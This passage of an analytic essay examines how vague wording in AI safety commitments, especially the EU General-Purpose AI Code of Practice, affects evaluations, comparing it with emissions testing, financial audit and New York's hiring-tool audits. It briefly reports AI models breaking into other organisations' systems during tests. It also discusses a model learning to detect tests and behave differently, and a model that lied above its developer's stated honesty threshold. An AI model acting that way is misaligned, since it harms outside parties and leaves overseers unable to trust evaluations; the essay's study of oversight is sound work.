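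The Code goes well beyond the Act on outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to evaluate the model too, with the same standards for access, time and resources. They can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. A firm that earns 2% of its income from OpenAI is probably independent and one that earns 90% probably isn't, but the glossary doesn't define the point at which fees create financial dependence.

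A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company can't normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This limit is stricter than the redaction clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent agreements, although those agreements give evaluators access to much more than the model.

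By the time the company releases the model, it sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain all the relevant results, a description of the elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

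A deliberate change to a model, such as a material gain from further training or longer reasoning, can require a new assessment and an updated report. The company must finish both before users get the new version. Google has signed the Code, so a material upgrade like February's Deep Think should have gone through this process before its release. The public can't check whether it did, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's law requires more publication, though it is weaker on almost everything else.

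### Where discretion returns

The Code handles some vague words better than others. It defines "appropriate", the word that weakened the Seoul commitments, as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Whether a method is appropriate therefore depends on whether it works, rather than on taste. The Code does not define "adequate", though that word governs access, computing budgets, staffing and the number of outside evaluators.

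| Wording | What limits it | What a company can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" | It must go beyond what other providers accept | That researchers disagree about which method is ahead |
| "Appropriate" | The method must be suitable and necessary for its purpose | That a cheaper method suits this particular risk |
| "Adequate" access and resources | Some examples, such as access to a version with few safeguards | That its evaluators didn't need more |
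| "Adequately qualified" evaluators | Expertise, information security and confidentiality | That nobody who applied was good enough |
| "Similarly safe or safer" | A comparison with an earlier model | That a rise in test scores was "minor" |

EU lawmakers have since explained "adequate" in another context. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits certain systems that can generate sexual images of people without their consent. Its recitals describe preventive measures as adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. An interpreter could apply that test to the Code but would not have to.

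The "similarly safe or safer" exception is the one most likely to matter, because developers release so many variants of their models. To use it, a company must expect the new model to create no materially different route to harm from the reference model. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. Much the same checks would have strengthened OpenAI's case for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1.

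But the reference model can be any model that went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It can qualify even if nobody has evaluated it under the Code. A company could therefore rely on a weak evaluation from early 2025 to exempt a new model from outside scrutiny.

The signatories did accept one general limit, which is that everyone should interpret the commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. They agreed that this "purposive interpretation" is particularly important because AI changes so quickly. A signatory that used a literal reading to avoid a useful test would therefore contradict a principle it had agreed to.

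### A weak evaluation under the Code

Suppose the firm with the three employees does a little more after training a model clearly stronger than its last. Three software engineers spend four days giving the finished model, with its safeguards on, 520 published requests for help with pathogens. The model refuses them all. The engineers report that they tested it adversarially and found no cause for concern, and the firm releases it in the EU.

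Under the Seoul commitments, the firm could defend this fairly comfortably. Under Article 55 alone, it would have to argue that the exercise was state of the art, which is hard but depends on expert evidence. The Code makes most of the failures easy to identify:

| What the firm did | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested only for biological risk | Commitments 2 and 3, which also cover cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Clear failure |
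| Used only a fixed list of requests | Measure 3.2, on open-ended testing | Clear failure |
| Used 520 published prompts that the model may have seen in training | Appendix 3.1, on rigour | Probable failure, since no minimum sample applies |
| Left the safeguards on and made no effort to get around them | Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 | Clear failure |
| Used engineers who knew no biology | Appendix 3.4, on expertise | Clear failure |
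| Took four days | Appendix 3.4, on time | Probable failure, since 20 business days is only an example |
| Asked no outsiders | Appendix 3.5 | Clear failure, unless it had searched and found nobody |

The firm can't use the "similarly safe" exception, because its new model is stronger. A breach by a more careful firm would be harder to prove. If that firm hired a biologist, tested for 15 days and gave two friendly consultancies limited access, nearly every dispute would be about what was "adequate".

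### Signing, not signing and waiting for a standard

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Under the Code's own terms, however, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code isn't law, even for companies that sign it, so a signatory that breaks one of its measures hasn't automatically broken the Act, but it has lost its easiest way to show compliance.

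The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made the same evaluation commitments as the full signatories. Meta isn't on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, partly because it thought the Code went far beyond the Act.

Meta had a point about outside evaluation. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", but The Decoder noted at the time that the Act itself doesn't provide for external audits. Under Article 55, a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it could offer a strong internal evaluation. The Commission might answer that outside testing has become part of the state of the art, now that most of the company's rivals have promised it.

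Article 55 makes the Code a stopgap until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A harmonised standard carries more weight than the Code because a company that follows it is presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to show that it didn't. Article 55 requires "standardised protocols", but the field has few official standards, and the standards bodies don't appear to have published a harmonised one for these models yet.

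The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. It could settle what "adequate" means much faster than a court could. The signatories would then be helping to set the standard for their own evaluations, but the AI Office can also issue its own guidance, and they have agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with that guidance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

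The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far above California's maximum.

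Access to models may matter more than the fines, because it would let the AI Office run its own tests and compare the results with the company's. Rules in force since 10 August cover the technical side of access and the appointment of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July amendment includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "adequate" is undefined for the Commission, as it is for the companies.

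That amendment also changed the Act's timetable, though mainly for other rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules on high-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment cites delayed standards as one reason for the change. Enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are both in that group.

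The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU.

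The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests last summer made the subject more urgent. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office had sent requests on subjects including security and external evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

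Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, partly because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for companies to assess risks during development as well. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and a voluntary code can't widen the Act's scope. By early December the Commission didn't appear to have fined anyone under Article 55 or announced a finding that a company's evaluation was inadequate.

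## Undefined tests and audits in other regulated fields

Companies in other industries have had to conduct tests and audits for much longer than AI developers have. Sociologists of law have described two ways a company can satisfy a law without fulfilling its purpose. One is creative compliance, which works especially well against precise wording, and the other is symbolic compliance, which arises from vague wording.

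### Creative compliance

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, by the legal sociologist Doreen McBarnet (2001), gives an example of what she calls creative compliance. When the British government proposed a tax on heating fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business expense and sold the institutions hot water, which wasn't taxable.

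The best example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include a subsidiary's debts in its own accounts if it owned more than half of the subsidiary's equity or controlled who sat on the subsidiary's board. A parent that wanted to hide debts could give its bank half the shares and let the bank appoint half the directors. The parent then met neither condition. But the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so with three directors on each side the parent would win every vote by six to three.

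In 1989 Parliament replaced the two conditions with a much broader test of whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up 50-50 joint ventures in which, they claimed, neither partner was in control, and both partners left the venture off their accounts. The broader test made the practice harder but didn't end it.

McBarnet's evidence comes from in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and businesspeople in Britain and Australia, some conducted with Christopher Whelan. Interviews are a good way to learn how such schemes work and how their designers think, but they can't show how often companies comply creatively. The claim that the practice is "pervasive" therefore has less support than the account of how it works.

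The interviews also help explain why regulators hesitate to use broad powers. A British panel could challenge accounts that followed every rule but didn't give a "true and fair view". By 2001 it had never used this power against creative compliance. Regulators feared losing in court, but also feared winning a judgment that others could exploit. In 1981 the government had successfully prosecuted directors who counted a company as a subsidiary before they fully owned it. Other companies then defended their orphan subsidiaries by citing the case as proof that they had to follow the literal definition. The AI Office could be similarly tempted never to test the EU Code of Practice's principle of purposive interpretation.

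### Symbolic compliance

In a summary of the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work, Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, which left employers to work out what compliance meant. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, none of which the law explicitly required. Over time, judges began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer hadn't discriminated, whether or not they worked, so companies had in effect helped to write the legal standard that applied to them.

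Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this idea on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth opinion from a set of about 51,000. Trained law students then recorded how the judge treated each policy or procedure. The researchers counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a policy as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In one such case, an employee had to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but observed that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

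Judges deferred in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then examined how judges' deference to employers' policies related to who won. In their statistical model, each policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. An employee with an even chance would drop to about 25%, compared with about 23% if the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate.

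Judges may decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards, and Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't rule this out. But the pattern remained when they controlled for judges' politics, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held for a type of ruling in which judges aren't allowed to draw inferences against the employee. I find this fairly persuasive evidence that judges weren't deliberately using the policies as an excuse, though it doesn't prove that the policies changed how the cases were decided.

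Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct. However, research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that employers promoted more women and minorities when they had concrete targets and were held accountable for meeting them, while diversity training had little effect.

AI developers now have many such structures, including safety frameworks, advisory groups and, under the White House accord, board committees. A court deciding whether a developer managed its risks properly might count these structures in the developer's favor. Edelman's work suggests the court should first ask whether the advisory group has ever changed a decision.

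### New York's audits of hiring tools

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer can't use an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" the employer's own judgement. That phrase is vague, so a city agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defined it in a rule after two rounds of public comment. The rule covers a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

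- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

This definition is precise, but it depends on facts that only the employer knows. The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and interviews and experience 30% each, but not if all three are weighted equally, although the same software is screening the same people. An employer that ranks 1,000 applicants by score and interviews the top 20 might argue that the score was only one factor, because the interviews came later. That argument is weak, since early screening counts as a decision in itself under the city's guidance. An employer that concludes it is outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone.

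The rule also defines the minimum content of an audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, for a ratio of 0.98. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.79, for Native American women. They are only 17 of the 2,571 people in the data, and an auditor could leave their ratio out because the rule allows auditors to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

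Unlike the White House accord, the city's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped develop or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

To study compliance, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for published audits and for the notices that employers must give candidates (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct any errors, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14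 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

Bad as these numbers look, they can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might use one that falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. If 10% of the 267 employers used a covered tool, about half of those complied. If 60% did, fewer than one in ten complied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

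The audits that employers did publish are also a poor guide to hiring software in general. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, all they could find by November 2024. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, or to stop using it, so the published results may be better than a typical tool's.

A checker with legal powers can find out more than a student with a web browser. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which it called "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one potential breach. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The wording of the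 law was the same in both reviews, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. Some of it could come from a stricter reading of the definition. But Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list inconsistent handling of complaints, little proactive enforcement and poor reviews of the audits themselves. (Their consultancy performs bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

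Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one. An employer could be fined about $546,500 for a year of daily use, but only if the city detects the violations.

### Vehicle emissions

Until 2017, the European Union tested new cars in a laboratory, using a procedure that defined almost every detail. Each car ran on rollers for 11 kilometres and just under 20 minutes, following a fixed sequence of speeds at a temperature between 20 and 30°C. The emissions limits were also exact. Under the Euro 6 standard, for example, a new diesel car could emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

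Because the test was predictable, manufacturers could design cars to do well on it. They could also prepare the test car, for instance by pumping up its tyres to reduce resistance. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records. It found that cars emitted about 9% more than the official figure in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. In a 2014 study of 15 modern diesel cars, it found that their average nitrogen oxide emissions on the road were about seven times the Euro 6 limit.

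Volkswagen went further and cheated on emissions tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesels emitted 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, though both cars had passed in the laboratory. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device", software that recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

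That was fraud, and no reasonable reading of the rules allowed it. Other software was closer to creative compliance. EU law banned defeat devices in 2007 but allowed them when needed to protect the engine against damage. Manufacturers argued that this exception covered software that reduced emission controls in ordinary cool weather, because the controls gradually clogged the engine with deposits. The rules were otherwise precise, but whether this software was legal in millions of cars depended on the meaning of "damage".

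The Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2020, ruling that the exception covered only sudden and exceptional damage, not gradual clogging or wear. In July 2022 it considered software that ran one emission control fully only between 15 and 33 degrees and below 1,000 metres. The Court held that a device that had to operate for most of the year in normal driving couldn't qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. Both rulings are sensible, but the first came 13 years after the EU adopted the exception.

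In the meantime, national authorities applied the rules. A manufacturer could choose where to seek approval, pay a testing firm in that country, and then sell the car throughout the EU. An American university and American regulators exposed Volkswagen, partly because the limits were exact. If the rules had only required an "appropriate" level of emissions, they could not have shown that a car emitted 35 times the limit.

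Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment. The route, traffic and weather vary, so a manufacturer can't design a car around one sequence of speeds. The EU at first allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and reduced this to 1.43 times, or 114 milligrams, from 2020. It justified part of the allowance by the uncertainty of the portable equipment's measurements.

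The EU also replaced the laboratory test in 2017, but the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions hasn't disappeared. The European Commission analysed fuel data recorded by cars first registered in 2021 and found that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, mainly because people charged them less often than the test assumed.

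### Financial audit

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must by law have their accounts audited. They pay the auditors themselves, but neither they nor the auditors decide what an audit must contain. After Enron and other companies collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board sets audit standards, inspects audits and can discipline audit firms, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* explains. Some reformers want a similar system for AI.

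Inspectors compare a firm's work with the standards, which cover matters such as how to choose a sample, test an estimate or check inventory. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors reported serious deficiencies in three of the 64 audits they reviewed. In one, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of its client's business units used to record revenue. For another unit, Deloitte's sample was too small. Inspectors could criticize the sample size because the profession has a standard on sampling. There is no comparable standard for how many prompts are enough to test an AI model.

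A deficiency of this type means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still be correct, and inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files but not the client's books. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
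|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and expected it to be 39% in 2024. Inspectors faulted a larger share of brokerage audits, 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

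Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these figures don't estimate the share of all audits that are deficient. At Deloitte, they chose 48 of the 64 audits by risk and 12 at random, and all three deficient audits came from the risky group. With no failures in 12 random audits, the true rate among ordinary audits could plausibly be as high as 22%. But the figures do show that large, experienced firms with detailed standards and annual inspections often fell short.

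The sharp improvement in 2025 is disputed. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%. He estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that luck explains their improvement from 2024. The government had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission above it, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed.

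He admits that this is speculation. The calculation about luck also assumes that inspectors chose similar audits in both years, and the PCAOB warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable over time. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the law keeps draft findings confidential. Elsewhere, though, the number of inspected company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, according to a survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions reported in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

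### What carries over to AI

| Case | How well the term was defined | Who interpreted it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audits | Precisely, but coverage depends on facts inside the company | Each employer, in the first instance | A city agency that did little proactive checking |
| Laboratory emissions test | Very precisely, with a vague exception for engine damage | Manufacturers and national authorities, until the Court ruled in 2020 | National authorities and testing firms that manufacturers paid |
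| Financial audit | In detailed standards that still require judgement | The PCAOB, subject to the Securities and Exchange Commission | PCAOB inspectors, on a sample of audits |

The emissions test had the most precise definition of the three, but its results still drifted away from what cars emitted on the road, so precision can't be enough. It helped once someone independent measured emissions, because an exact limit made it possible to prove a suspected breach. The comptroller's review in New York also suggests that a better checker can find many more problems under the same wording. Financial audit combines detailed definitions with an outside interpreter and regular inspection. Its deficiency rates look worse than New York's record of one potential breach, partly because competent inspectors were looking for problems.

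Three cases can't show how much each factor contributes, and AI models differ from cars and accounts in how directly they can be checked. Nitrogen oxides have an agreed unit of measurement, and an auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. A regulator that copied the PCAOB today could inspect whether developers followed a procedure, but it might not know whether the procedure was any good.

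The PCAOB also has far more cases to learn from. It reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025, and many of them involved the same questions about revenue and inventory. Frontier developers release fewer models, and each may have abilities that the last one lacked.

The Volkswagen case is most similar to AI testing when a model behaves differently because it detects a test. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. During training, a model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, and its behaviour could then mislead its developer as well as the regulator.

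Evaluators also cannot simply copy the move to road testing. A car being tested for emissions on a public road is about as dangerous as any other car. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a test with access to real computer systems, and in 2026 several models that gained such access during tests broke into other organisations' systems.

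## How far unclear wording explains unmet commitments

Europe's old emissions test defined almost everything, and cars still polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. So clear wording doesn't guarantee good conduct, but unclear wording may still do harm. Critics of AI developers often claim that vague promises let companies do less than they appeared to promise. This is a claim about causes, and it depends on four premises:

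1. The wording allowed practices of different strength.
2. The company chose one of the weaker practices.
3. People who relied on the promise reasonably expected a stronger one.
4. Clearer wording would have changed what the company did.

Anyone can read a commitment and check whether its wording allowed several practices. To show that the company chose a weak one, a critic needs facts about its conduct, which it may not have published. What people reasonably expected depends on the rest of the document, the company's publicity and common practice at the time. It is hardest to show that clearer wording would have helped, because that concerns something that didn't happen. The best evidence would be a comparison, such as between a loose promise and a strict one by the same company.

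A critic of the imaginary firm whose three employees filed a note could probably establish the first three premises. But if the Seoul text had required a month of testing, the firm might have done it, ignored the requirement or refused to sign. The loose wording caused the weak practice only if the firm would have done the month of testing.

The critic's argument requires all four premises to be true. Someone who is 80% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41% sure that the wording caused the failure to meet the commitment.

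### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had done external red teaming. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met.

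The mean score was 53.3% and the median 50%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

A company can score zero on an indicator without having broken a promise, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.) A company might protect its weights well but not publish how, because the details could help a thief.

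Some scores may be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the commitments' wording was too vague to support a stricter test.

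The rate of disagreement between scorers is the most useful result on the question of wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Two people awarding points at random, each at the average rate, would have agreed about half the time, so the researchers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, along with uneven documentation by the companies.

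Two researchers who had studied the commitments closely often couldn't agree on whether a company had met them. This is good evidence that the text allowed different practices. It also makes it harder to argue that the public reasonably expected a particular stronger practice.

The study also allows a rough test of whether clearer wording changes conduct. If it does, companies should have done better on their more concrete promises. One of the most concrete was to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws, or to include AI in an existing bounty programme. A bounty works only if people know about it, so companies had every reason to publicise theirs. Yet the average score was 34.4%, and eight of the sixteen companies scored nothing. By contrast, all sixteen got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which companies like to advertise, even though the indicator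 doesn't specify how much to report.

Incentives seem to predict these results better than wording does. However, the comparison is small, and some signatories don't primarily develop models, so a promise about AI bounties may have suited them badly.

Scores also varied a lot between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. All sixteen had made the same eight commitments (with a slightly different definition of which models they covered), so the wording can't explain by itself why some did more than others. But loose wording would produce this kind of spread, because it lets each company decide how much to do, and that decision could depend on money, public scrutiny or a real interest in safety.

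### What twelve frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored what twelve companies promised in their frameworks, not what the companies did. They used 65 weighted criteria that they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54%.

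These scores rate documents, so a company with careful staff would do badly if its framework was thin, and a company could do well with a detailed framework that it ignored. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. They also checked whether a framework contained a provision, not whether the provision was any good, so a company could earn points for a danger threshold set so high that no model would reach it. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

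Stelling and colleagues deliberately scored "we may consider" lower than "we will", so a low score is not independent evidence that discretionary language leads to weak practice. For example, Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, partly because Google used more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Broader ratings, which include what companies do, put Google ahead of Meta.

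The study is more helpful on why the frameworks are vague. If the cause were immature science, companies would be vague about how to measure risk but firm about who makes decisions and who checks them. These are the scores for each part of the frameworks:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best provision |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
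| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

The right-hand column fits the explanation that commitments are vague because the science is immature. Other industries worked out long ago how to organise audits and oversight, so a few developers could write good provisions on them, while none has written very good ones on risk analysis. But the typical company did almost as badly on governance as on risk analysis, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. A company doesn't need better tests to decide who may stop a release, so something other than immature science must explain much of the vagueness.

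### The review that NPR reported

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. NPR stations carried WBUR's report on the index, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), in July 2026.

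According to the review, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, gave the details to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally but now promises only to consider pausing if competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely". The companies changed the promises themselves, so they did not have to rely on a generous reading of the old wording.

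The reviewers also criticised what the companies did. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", so whether they finished before deployment depends on whether internal use counts as deployment.

The grades are the opinions of a fairly worried group of experts. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute couldn't verify the companies' claims. Four companies didn't answer its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The finding on pause pledges is more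 reliable than the grades, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

Five companies appear in both the framework study and the July review, which allows a crude comparison of promises with practice:

| Company | Score for its written framework | Grade for the risk assessments it carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ |
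| xAI | 16% | D- |

Apart from Google DeepMind, the companies with firmer promises did better in practice, which fits the view that clear wording improves conduct. But five companies is a small sample, and a rich company with a large safety team might write a better framework and run better tests without one causing the other.

### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025, xAI set a numerical limit in its safety framework. According to Gallagher, the rule barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, which would move a score near 50% by only about three points in either direction if the test had 1,000 questions.

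xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. There is something to this, since a programmer's tool may never face the kind of conversation that MASK tests. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. In any case, the rule as Gallagher reports it has no exemption for coding models, and xAI could have written one a week earlier.

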